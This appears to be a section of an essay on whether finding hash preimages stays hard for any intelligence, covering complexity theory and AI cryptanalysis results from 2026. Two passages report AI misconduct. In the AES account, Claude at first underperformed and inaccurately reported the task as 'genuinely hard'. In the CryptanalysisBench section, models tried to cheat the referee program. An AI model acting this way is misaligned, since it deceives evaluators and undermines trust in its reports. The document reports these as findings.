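Experts disagree much more about how soon a proof might come. Fortnow, who also believes P ≠ NP, doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a human or a machine. But Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, felt for the first time that one "is not far". His reason was OpenAI's proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two $n \times n$ tables grows essentially as $n^{9/4}$. He had never expected proving that it grows faster than $n^2$ to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Fortnow is pessimistic because no known technique can handle unrestricted computation. That is a good reason to doubt that the methods behind OpenAI's proof will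 also prove P ≠ NP, but a weaker reason to expect no new methods for decades. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that less than five years earlier he had not imagined AI would find proofs by itself.

Rumours also circulated that AI companies had gone further in secret. Aaronson was "virtually certain" that they held unpublished cryptographic results, but much less sure what the results were. Two days later, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) reported specific information about one coming breakthrough, which would not endanger any system in use, but only rumours of more dangerous ones. Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography the following Monday. These results do not settle P versus NP, and rumours of others are not evidence about hash functions.

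### Why hardness is hard to prove

One fast algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy, but a proof that it is hard has to rule out every fast algorithm, including ones that work in ways nobody understands. Fortnow points out that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to cover every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A reader of the blog objected that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, once looked hopeless for the same reason. Mathematicians eventually proved it, even though they had to rule out every possible denser arrangement.

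Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described a more specific obstacle in 1994. Many proofs that a function needs a large circuit use some property that separates complicated functions from simple ones. A function that gives a yes or no for each string of $n$ bits can be written as a table of its $2^n$ answers. Razborov and Rudich call a proof "natural" if a reasonably fast algorithm can check a table for the property (constructivity), a large enough share of all possible tables have it (largeness), and no function with a small circuit has it.

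Such a property could be used to break codes. Given a sufficiently strong one-way function, cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions, which use a short secret key to produce tables that look random. A small circuit can compute a pseudorandom function, so its table never has the property. A truly random table has it often enough for a test to tell the two apart. Aaronson explains in *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought* that anyone with this test could break one-way functions in subexponential time, which would undermine almost all of modern cryptography. So if one-way functions are as strong as cryptographers think, NP problems do need large circuits, but no natural proof can show it.

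The natural-proofs barrier does not make a proof impossible. *Why are circuit lowerbounds so difficult?*, a draft textbook chapter, compares it to a 1970s result by Baker, Gill and Solovay, who showed that another method, diagonalization, cannot settle P versus NP alone. Diagonalization proves a problem hard by constructing it to disagree with every fast algorithm on at least one input. It can avoid the natural-proofs barrier because it can single out one specially built function without using a property that many functions share. Aaronson thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoided the barrier this way. Combining methods might therefore succeed where each one alone cannot.

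### Preimages in Impagliazzo's five worlds

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave open whether preimages are hard to find. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, divides the possibilities into five worlds and compares them through a contest in which a schoolteacher, Grouse, tries to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss with a problem that Gauss cannot solve. Grouse has to show the class the answer afterwards, so the class must be able to check it easily.

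In Algorithmica, P = NP or something nearly as good is true, so Grouse cannot set a problem whose solution is easy to check but hard to find. A SHA-256 preimage is as easy to find as any other short, checkable answer. This removes the supposed counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, because generic search, which takes any objective as input, would be efficient for every goal whose success is quick to check. Impagliazzo imagines programmers who only describe the output they want and leave the computer to produce it.

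That is true only if P = NP in a practical sense. Impagliazzo sets aside the question of whether an algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps would be feasible. For $n = 256$ that is $2^{800}$ steps, far more than the $2^{256}$ that brute force needs. In *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, says that a proof that P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, but not necessarily in practice. Impagliazzo also assumes that people know whatever algorithms exist, but a proof that P = NP might not supply one.

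In Heuristica, some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but hard instances are hard to find. Grouse might spend a week thinking up a problem that takes Gauss more than a day to solve. An agent could invert nearly all randomly generated hash values. It could also find an input whose hash is all zeros. This is because NP problems are easy on average for every way of quickly generating instances, including picking all zeros every time. An agent could still get stuck on a long chain of problems in which each solution leads to the next problem. If solving each problem takes twice as long as coming up with it, counting all the work on earlier problems as part of coming up with it, the total time triples at every step.

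Impagliazzo thinks Pessiland is the worst of his five possible worlds. People there can generate puzzles that are hard on average, but cannot generate a hard puzzle together with its solution. One-way functions do not exist, so the hash of a random input is easy to invert, though a specially chosen hash value such as all zeros might be a rare exception. Many other searches remain infeasible. An agent in Pessiland could easily have an unachievable goal, but the goal could not be to find an answer that someone else had hidden in advance.

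In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist. In the game that defines them, Grouse can play the referee and Gauss the inverter. Gauss fails, and Grouse can reveal the original input. Gauss's task is the preimage goal, which no agent limited to polynomial time can achieve in this world. People who already share a key can send each other secret messages, but strangers cannot agree on a secret over a public channel.

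Cryptomania has the same one-way functions as Minicrypt and adds public-key cryptography (Portela, 2016, *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, slides on Impagliazzo's paper). The addition doesn't affect the preimage goal. Breaking every public-key system would move us from Cryptomania to Minicrypt but could leave hash functions as strong as before.

Fortnow describes another possibility, "Optiland", where AI brings most of the benefits of P = NP but cryptography remains secure. He thinks we are getting close to it, and finds it hard to name anything apart from code-breaking that still needs P = NP. If he is right, cryptographic goals are unusual, because greater intelligence makes most other goals easier.

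### One-way functions and shortest programs

Whether we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, rather than one of the other three worlds, turns out to depend on a problem that has nothing obvious to do with secrets. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a time limit:

$$K^t(x) = \min\{\,|\Pi| : \text{program } \Pi \text{ prints } x \text{ within } t(|x|) \text{ steps}\,\}.$$

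A million zeros have a very short program. Most strings of a million random bits have none much shorter than the string itself.

Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is "mildly hard on average". This means that, for some polynomial $p$, every fast algorithm fails to compute $K^t$ for at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of strings of length $n$, once $n$ is large enough. The result holds for every polynomial time limit $t(n) \ge (1+\varepsilon)n$, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$.

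To get a one-way function from the hardness of $K^t$, Liu and Pass define a function whose input is a number $\ell$ and a string of bits. It runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for the permitted time, then outputs $\ell$ and whatever the program printed. Inverting this function on the pair $(\ell, z)$ means finding an $\ell$-bit program that prints $z$. Someone who could do that could find the complexity of $z$ by trying $\ell = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ until one succeeded. So if the complexity is hard to calculate, the function must be hard to invert. The function is only weakly one-way, since an inverter might fail on only a small share of inputs, but a standard construction turns it into an ordinary one-way function.

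The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The seed and the generator's code together make a short program for that string, whereas a truly random string almost never has one. An algorithm that calculated $K^t$ perfectly could therefore tell the generator's outputs from random strings. An imperfect algorithm might fail on exactly those outputs, because they are a tiny share of all strings. Liu and Pass avoid this problem with a generator that adds only a few bits and keeps nearly all the randomness of its seed. Its outputs are spread over so many strings that an algorithm with few errors cannot get most of them wrong.

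The equivalence does not show that one-way functions exist, because nobody has proved that $K^t$ is hard on average either, but it does make the question less specific to codes. Liu and Pass also cite a 1990 result by Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin that links one-way functions to prediction. One-way functions exist if and only if some fast random process produces output that no fast algorithm can continue realistically after seeing the beginning. Bostrom counts prediction as part of intelligence, so if hash-like goals are out of reach, this part of intelligence has a limit too.

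### Hard goals that need no conjecture

Cryptography is not needed just to find a goal that no level of intelligence can achieve. Yudkowsky's contradictory goal about apples is one such goal.

Another example is deciding, for every computer program, whether it eventually halts or runs forever. Suppose a program $H$ could do this. Then a program $D$ could run $H$ on $D$ itself, halt if $H$ outputs "runs forever", and run forever if $H$ outputs "halts". So $H$ is wrong about $D$, and the same argument applies to any other candidate, whatever its running time. But the goal is impossible only because it covers infinitely many programs. For any single program, either "halts" or "runs forever" is correct, and a trivial agent could print the right one by luck.

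Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an $n \times n$ board is computable but takes exponential time as $n$ grows, provided that no rule cuts long games short. Their theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary $8 \times 8$ board, and it doesn't settle whether typical positions on large boards are hard. An agent might play superbly and make mistakes only in contrived positions that no opponent ever reaches.

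defuse.ca's *A Plausible Reason It's So Hard To Prove P!=NP* (2022) explains why unconditional proofs are available for halting and for exponential-time problems. Both rely on diagonalization, so the hard problem exists because someone built it to disagree with every algorithm in question. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein could then show that large chessboards can encode any exponential-time problem. Nobody has found a way to do the same for hash functions.

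| Goal | Is it proved to be out of reach? | Does a solution exist? | Is success quick to check? | Are typical instances hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a number of apples both even and odd | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, all are impossible |
| Decide halting for every program | Yes, even with unlimited time | Yes, but no program gives every answer | No | The proof does not settle this |
| Play perfectly on $n \times n$ boards | Yes, in polynomial time | Yes | No quick check is known | The proof does not settle this |
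| Find a preimage of a random input's hash | No, this is a conjecture | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the conjecture is true |

The first three goals already show that "any goal" in the orthogonality thesis cannot mean "any achievement", but a defender of the thesis can fairly easily dismiss them as incoherent, infinite or hard only in unusual cases. The goal of finding a preimage is harder to dismiss. If someone computed the hash value from an input, a solution exists. The goal is also short to state, a proposed solution is easy to check, and if the function is one-way, almost every instance is hard for any efficient agent. The drawback of this example is that an agent might one day find a shortcut.

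## What people and AI systems have achieved against real ciphers and hashes

Cryptographers have found many such shortcuts. Most of the functions they have broken were new or obscure, but a few had protected websites and software for years. In 2026, AI systems began to find shortcuts too. If extra intelligence does not make hash preimages easier to find, attackers should have failed to find them while achieving other cryptographic goals.

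### Two broken hashes and a scheme that fell to a laptop

MD5 is a hash function with 128-bit outputs that programmers once used almost everywhere. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced two inputs with the same MD5 value, and a laptop can now find such a collision in seconds. Finding a preimage is much harder. The best published attack, which Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki presented in 2009, takes about $2^{123.4}$ steps, only about 24 times fewer than brute force. A billion machines that each took a billion steps a second would need more than 400 billion years to finish the attack. Cryptographers have long told people to stop using MD5, yet an agent still could not feasibly find an MD5 preimage.

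SHA-1, which has 160-bit outputs, has a similar history. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI found the first collision in 2017, using about $2^{63}$ evaluations where brute force would need about $2^{80}$. The attack relied on a flaw in how SHA-1 mixes its input. Aumasson (2026) explains in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that certain small changes to the input were exceptionally likely to produce a predictable change later in the computation. Nobody has published a preimage attack on full SHA-1 that does much better than brute force.

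SIKE, a public-key scheme meant to resist quantum computers, had reached the fourth round of a NIST competition, and breaking it was thought to be impossible. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered its keys in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Their main tool was a 1997 geometry theorem that nobody had thought to apply to SIKE. The attack runs in polynomial time, so longer keys would not have made the scheme secure.

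### Claude's attacks of July 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two main attacks that the model Claude Mythos Preview developed, each using roughly $100,000 of computing.

The first is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets people prove that a message came from them. HAWK was in the third round of another NIST competition, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Several copies of Claude worked on the attack for about 60 hours. The researcher supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. The crucial idea was to use a hidden symmetry of HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but had not shown whether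 anyone could find the symmetry. One copy dismissed the idea as infeasible, a second worked it out, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published code that carries out the attack. For the larger versions, The Hacker News (2026) gives estimated drops from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ steps and from $2^{288}$ to $2^{182}$, so attacks on them are still impractical. Doubling the key size would restore the original security, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal, and its designers withdrew it from the competition.

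In the second attack, Claude targeted a seven-round version of AES-128, which normally scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Claude found a way to skip a step in which the attacker tries 256 possible values. This adds work elsewhere, but the attack is still 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, depending on how one measures running time. The attacker must still persuade the key's owner to encrypt $2^{105}$ blocks of the attacker's choosing, which would take a billion machines, each encrypting a billion blocks a second, more than a million years.

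Claude didn't really try at first, reporting that there was nothing easy to find and that AES with five or six rounds was "just genuinely hard". A researcher replied that models tend to think the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. After a few more such messages, Claude had the new attack within about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

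Anthropic then tried other targets, including LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of those rounds needed $2^{98}$ pairs of plaintexts. Claude's attack needs fewer than $2^{30}$ plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | $2^{64}$ steps | $2^{38}$ steps |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | impractical | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
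| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | $2^{98}$ plaintext pairs, $2^{86}$ work | under $2^{30}$ plaintexts, under an hour |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | over $2^{70}$ plaintext pairs, $2^{90}$ decryptions | practical |
| SHA-1, the Poseidon hash, the Salsa20 cipher | not given | less than 10 times better |

The last row matters most for hash preimages. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the gain against SHA-1 applies to collisions or preimages, but even if it applies to preimages, a tenfold gain would only reduce a search of $2^{160}$ steps to about $2^{157}$.

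Dramatic results against part of a cipher, like those for LEA and Serpent, may be a poor guide to the security of the whole cipher, because the cost of an attack can jump when one round is added. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best attacks on AES at about $2^{16}$ steps for five rounds, $2^{40}$ for six and $2^{100}$ for seven. The best known attack on all ten rounds is still the biclique method, which is only a few times faster than brute force. Lowering the exponent by 8 to 10 at seven rounds does not help an agent read a message encrypted with full AES.

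### A benchmark of 191 ciphers, hashes and signatures

Anthropic's researchers chose their own targets and reported their successes. CryptanalysisBench, which some of them built with academic cryptographers, gives a better idea of how often such attempts fail. Most of its 191 targets are entries in NIST competitions, including many that NIST eliminated early. The AI system gets a target's source code and must write a program that wins a precisely defined game, such as recovering a secret key, forging a message or finding a hash collision. A referee program holds the secrets and reruns the attack with new ones, so a plausible but wrong argument does not count as a success.

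Fluri and colleagues found published practical attacks for 49 of the targets. For the other 142, they found no published attack quick enough to serve as an ordinary test, so they also made three weakened versions of each by cutting rounds or shrinking keys. Each model had two attempts of two hours per task, and a task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded. They gave the strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, a second run of the whole benchmark with sixteen hours per attempt.

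| Targets | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known practical attack | 65.3% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 85.7% | 95.9% |
| Weakened: easy | 14.3% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| Weakened: medium | 9.3% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 23.6% | 30.7% |
| Weakened: hard | 8.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 8.5% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
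| No known practical attack, full strength | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 8.9% | 15.6% |

The bottom row overstates the models' success against the underlying mathematics. In the two-hour runs they broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of the attacks exploited mistakes in the sample code, such as a pointer error that made a hash skip parts of the message. Two more exploited gaps in the written specification. Only the attacks on SpoC and KINDI exploited flaws in the designs themselves.

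SpoC is a cipher that also detects tampering. Its 128-bit version skips a mixing step when the message is empty, and Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that this exposes the whole key after two requests. KINDI is a method for agreeing on keys. Its designers left out a standard safety check because they had a proof that it was unnecessary, but Mythos 5 found an attack that exposed an error in the proof. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before. Both schemes were losing entries in competitions, so probably few experts had studied them closely.

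The models may have recalled some of the successful attacks in the top row rather than worked them out, since all of those attacks are public. Fluri and colleagues checked this with AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Researchers had published an attack on it in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attacker sees one secret used with many different public settings, and the task is harder with fewer settings. Two models succeeded with 25 settings, using a trick that is not in the published paper, so they can do original work. None succeeded with 15 or 11, which the published method can handle, and none rediscovered that method.

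More time mostly helped the models finish attacks. Of the 57 tasks that Mythos 5 solved only in the longer run, it had already found the weakness in roughly 49 during the shorter one. One of the tasks it gained was SIKE, which it broke after 8.9 hours. The additional successful attacks on full-strength targets again mostly exploited coding mistakes. When the models faced a sound design at full strength, they usually concluded that it was secure, and most then spent their remaining time trying to find a way to cheat the referee program.

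For hash functions, the benchmark's goal is to find a collision rather than a preimage, and the models found collisions for several weakened hashes. Preimages are much harder to find than collisions, so these results give little reason to expect a preimage for a full-strength hash. But the benchmark's time limits exclude any attack that would take, say, $2^{90}$ steps. An AI system could score nothing on the benchmark even if it found such a shortcut and refuted the conjecture that brute force is best.

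### The lattice results of November 2026

NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, also depend on lattices. They use "structured" lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern. The pattern keeps the keys short, but an attacker might exploit it.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers with results from an unreleased Claude model. One proves that a quantum computer can exploit the pattern, at least for very large lattices. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography (Martin, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026). Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography researcher who saw the work early, said it seemed to come entirely from prompting Claude (ABC News, *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*, 2026).

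A new panel of academic cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), examined the attack before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time, apart from polynomial factors, as

$$n^{O(\log n)},$$

where $n$ is the size of each repeating piece and the number of pieces, $k$, stays fixed. Such a running time is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than $2^n$, which is a surprisingly weak level of protection for a scheme that is supposed to last for decades.

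The attack doesn't endanger the standards themselves. They use $n = 256$, and $256^{\log_2 256}$ is only $2^{64}$, but the formula leaves out constants and other factors that are enormous. CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still infeasible. The speed-up also applies to growth in $n$, whereas the standards keep $n$ at 256 and gain strength by adding pieces. The panel still expects people to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice.

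HAWK and the lattice standards show why it matters which kind of hardness a claim is about. Claude's attack on HAWK reduced the computation needed to recover real keys by a factor of millions, but it takes exponential time, so HAWK may still be hard to break in the sense that the definition of a one-way function requires. The November attack changed the theory much more but didn't reduce the computation needed to recover any key. Even a running time of $n^{O(\log n)}$ is more than polynomial, so the attack alone doesn't show that the lattice problems are easy by that definition.

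Anthropic found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system. CIRG mentions separate attacks in which ordinary computers use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks are unlikely to be practical, because OpenAI's algorithm saves no work on inputs of realistic size.

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to move to them faster and called on cryptographers to revisit their projections because AI tools are becoming more capable.

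### Undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries, still unpublished, that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also report that the National Security Agency separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. The guidance doesn't describe those methods as broken.

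A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

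These statements offer indirect evidence about hash functions. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, is built entirely from hash functions and can use SHA-256. Anyone who could find SHA-256 preimages could attack it, so a serious preimage attack would be hard to reconcile with the companies' assurance. The proposed remedy also suggests that the problem is not in AES or SHA-256, because moving to post-quantum standards would replace public-key systems such as RSA but would not repair either of them. The weaknesses are most likely in older public-key cryptography, but this is an inference from a few carefully worded sentences.

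### Whether ciphers and hashes give insight anything to work with

The attacks on SIKE, HAWK and the structured lattices all exploited their rich mathematical structure. Attacks have so far weakened AES and SHA-256 very little. Aumasson, who helped design the BLAKE family of hash functions, thinks this difference is no accident. He is confident that language models won't break any established scheme, mainly because he thinks a good cipher or hash contains nothing that insight could exploit.

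A public-key system needs structure so that its owner can use a secret to reverse an operation that nobody else can. A hash function doesn't need that structure, so its designers can scramble the input however they like. BLAKE3 does this with a long sequence of additions, bit rotations and XORs. (An XOR compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ.) A description that makes additions simple makes XORs complicated, and vice versa. For example, flipping a number's last bit with an XOR adds 1 if the number is even but subtracts 1 if it is odd. Adding 1 to 6 changes one bit, from 0110 to 0111, while adding 1 to 7 changes all four, from 0111 to 1000. After enough rounds of mixing, no simple description of the whole function is supposed to remain.

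Aumasson quotes fellow cryptographer Matthew Green, who compares cipher design to driving a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement. Green doubts that "many new raw intelligence-hours" will make much difference to the result.

The exceptions fit the argument because they have mathematical structure. Some newer hashes, including Poseidon, have a clean algebraic form because other cryptographic tools need one, and Aumasson doesn't extend his confidence about structure to them. An older hash, VSH, used arithmetic like RSA's, which let its designers prove that collisions are hard to find, but it turned out not to resist preimage attacks.

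Aumasson also argues that nearly all attacks on ciphers and hashes are variations on differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a change in the input affects the output. Researchers have studied such attacks for decades, often by running experiments and looking for small statistical biases, so he thinks AI systems are unlikely to discover a wholly new kind. This is the weaker part of his case, because a field can look thoroughly explored to everyone outside a small group that knows more. Designers at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s but kept it secret, and it was new to the public when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990.

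Anthropic warns against assuming that AI systems will plateau at their current level. It reports that within a year, language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. Scores from Fluri and colleagues support this. Of the 49 schemes with a known practical attack, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine and Mythos 5 broke 42.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic expects dormant weaknesses mainly in ciphers that have had too little scrutiny, while Aumasson is talking about the few that have had the most. They do differ on how to interpret a failed search. Aumasson suggests that the most significant thing about Claude's work on AES may be that it found nothing stronger. But the same model had first reported that there was nothing to find in reduced AES, then proved itself wrong after a little encouragement. A failed search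 by an AI system is good evidence of a cipher's strength only if the system tried hard, so CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which cryptographic systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

The rapid progress also has less bearing on SHA-256 than the scores suggest. Most of it came from applying known methods faster and more thoroughly, which works well on neglected designs but poorly on those that cryptographers have already attacked with every known method. Breaking full AES or SHA-256 would probably require a new idea. AI systems have had such ideas in other parts of mathematics and might have one here, but it would work only if the design has a weakness to exploit.

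### What a discovery can change

When the AI companies disclosed their unpublished findings, they pointed out that the weaknesses "have always existed". The same is true of SIKE, whose keys were as easy to recover in 2021 as in 2023, although nobody knew how in 2021.

Let $K(f)$ be the cost of the cheapest known attack that usually works on random instances of a function $f$, and $C(f)$ the cost of the cheapest attack that is possible at all, known or not, without counting the effort of discovering it. Then

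$$C(f) \le K(f).$$

Research can lower $K$ but has no effect on $C$. Claude's work on HAWK-256 lowered $K$ from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, so $C had been at most $2^{38}$ from the day the designers published the scheme. A more intelligent attacker can discover that a function was never one-way, but cannot make a one-way function easy to invert.

For SHA-256 preimages, $K$ is about $2^{256}$ and nobody knows $C$. The history of MD5 is mildly reassuring, since cryptographers learned to produce collisions at will but lowered the exponent for preimages by only 4.6. A far more intelligent agent might greatly reduce $K$ for SHA-256, but never below $C$, which already accounts for every attack that anyone could discover. The agent will get its preimage if $C$ is low enough, in which case the goal was tractable all along, but no discovery will help if $C$ is out of reach.

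## For whom a preimage is hard

The cost $C(f)$ is defined for an attack that usually works on random instances of $f$. An agent usually has a narrower goal, such as finding an input for just one particular hash value, like the string of 256 zeros. A function can be hard to invert on random instances even though each single instance has a very short solution.

### A program that prints the answer

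If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, about 256 of the $2^{264}$ strings of 33 bytes have an all-zero hash. The chance that none does is about $e^{-256}$, or one in $10^{111}$. A program that just prints one of these strings is a few dozen bytes long and achieves the goal at once, but nobody knows such a program.

Rogaway's *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2007) discusses the same difficulty for collisions. A hash function with $n$-bit outputs has more inputs of length up to $n$ than outputs, so two of these inputs must share an output. Every hash function therefore has a short, fast program that prints such a pair. If "collision-resistant" meant that no efficient program outputs a collision, no hash function would qualify. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains that people who call SHA-512 collision-resistant mean that no human knows the program, which is awkward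 to express in mathematics.

Theorists usually avoid this problem by defining a family of hash functions. A public key selects one member at random, and the attacker has to find a collision in that one. A program with a single stored collision is then almost useless. Rogaway objects that this doesn't describe reality, because NIST published one SHA-1 and never claimed to have drawn it at random. He prefers to keep the single function and prove theorems that give an explicit recipe for turning any successful attack on a protocol into a collision. Anyone who can break the protocol can then find a collision, even if they don't understand their own method, which might amount to "having a brain in your head that does some task well".

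The argument needs two changes before it applies to preimages. First, it can cover only hash values that have a preimage. A collision always exists, but a hash value may have no preimage, like 2 in the toy hash function.

The other change is that in the game that defines a one-way function, the referee draws a random input after the inverter is fixed. A program that always prints the same string therefore wins against SHA-256 with a probability of only about $2^{-256}$. An attacker who wants a collision in a fixed function receives no challenge, so one stored answer wins every time. To rule out stored answers, a definition must put randomness in the challenge, in the choice of function or in both, which is partly why Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004), in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, needed seven definitions to cover preimages, second preimages and collisions.

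So Rogaway's argument doesn't undermine the definition of a one-way function, but that definition doesn't apply to the goal of finding an input whose hash is all zeros. The goal involves one fixed function and one fixed value, with nothing chosen at random.

### Agents that start with the answer

The orthogonality thesis considers goals one at a time. Imagine $2^{264}$ agents that all want a string with an all-zero hash and are identical except that each begins by trying a different 33-byte string. About 256 of them succeed on the first try, however unintelligent they are. The claim that every possible agent would fail at this goal is therefore too strong.

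The existence of lucky agents doesn't mean that anyone could build one on purpose. Anyone who could identify one could run it and read off the preimage, so identifying the agent takes at least as much computation as finding the preimage, minus the trivial amount needed to run the agent. An engineer who built the agents one after another and tested each would in effect be doing a brute-force search.

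Counting the computation needed to find the agent invites the same trick, because a short program exists that prints the lucky agent, and another exists that prints that program. To stop this regress, Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, suggest counting an attack only if a small program can produce it with limited computing resources. The size limit is meant to keep the program from simply containing the attack. This works for attacks that rely on gigantic tables, but a 33-byte answer fits into almost any program. For collisions, Bernstein and Lange think their definition makes sense once a hash's output is larger than the programs the definition allows, perhaps a megabyte. They leave the collision resistance of SHA-512 as an open problem, and a preimage of one fixed SHA-256 value raises the same difficulty.

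They also give a reason to think that real attackers obey such a limit. A small program could describe a chip that simulates a simple world, such as Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. If the simulated world were large enough, intelligent life might evolve there, and the chip could set it to work on a cipher. This is speculative, but it suggests that the hardness of a single hash value can sensibly be understood as a claim about agents that evolve, or that someone designs, without the answer built in.

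### Advice written before the challenge

An inverter designed for a single input length can contain stored advice. The definition of a one-way function is still meaningful because the advice is fixed before the referee draws the instance. If the advice contains preimages for $k$ of $2^n$ equally likely values, the inverter succeeds with probability $k/2^n$, which is negligible when $k$ is polynomial in $n$.

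Advice can be more useful than a list of answers. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2019), in *The Function-Inversion Problem*, describe attacks in two phases. In the first, an algorithm studies the function and writes an advice string of $S$ bits. In the second, another algorithm receives the advice and a challenge, and evaluates the function up to $T$ times to find a preimage. Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that if the function has $N$ possible inputs and the attack treats it as a black box, then, apart from logarithmic factors,

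$$S\,T \ge N.$$

For $N = 2^{128}$, an attacker with $2^{40}$ bits of advice, which would fit on a large memory card, still needs roughly $2^{88}$ evaluations. Since $N$ is $2^n$ for $n$-bit inputs, the advice size $S$ and the number of evaluations $T$ cannot both be polynomial in $n$. Yao's bound shows that advice alone cannot make every function easy to invert, but it doesn't cover attacks that exploit a function's internal structure, so it proves nothing about SHA-256.

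An agent can therefore prepare for a function, but preparing for an instance it has not yet seen is much harder. The all-zero value is an exception, because everyone has known it since SHA-256 was published. The ideal advice for that value is 33 bytes long.

### Minds that already know the input or a secret

The referee in the preimage game doesn't have to search for a preimage, because it chose the input. Neither does anyone who sets a password and later sees its hash. The inverter could be far more intelligent than the referee and still fail to find a preimage.

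Partial knowledge helps too. Suppose an agent knows that the input was eight lowercase letters. There are $26^8$ such inputs, or about 209 billion, and a machine that tries a billion a second can test them all in about three and a half minutes. The search is short because the agent has far fewer candidates to try, although SHA-256 itself is no weaker.

Some functions come with a trapdoor, a secret that makes inversion easy for whoever holds it. RSA is the standard example. Take the product of two primes from earlier, $N = 1{,}931 \times 3{,}571 = 6{,}895{,}601$, and let the function raise its input to the 11th power and keep the remainder after dividing by $N$. The input 5 gives

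$$5^{11} = 48{,}828{,}125 = 7 \times 6{,}895{,}601 + 558{,}918,$$

so the output is 558,918. Someone who knows the primes can calculate $1{,}930 \times 3{,}570 = 6{,}890{,}100$ and then find a number $d$ for which $11d$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by it. Here $d = 2{,}505{,}491$. Raising 558,918 to the power $d$ and keeping the remainder after dividing by $N$ gives back 5. Repeated squaring does this in at most 42 multiplications. Everyone else knows $N$ and the exponent 11, but as far as anyone knows, their best general approach is to factor $N$ first, which is impractical on an ordinary computer when the primes are of realistic size.

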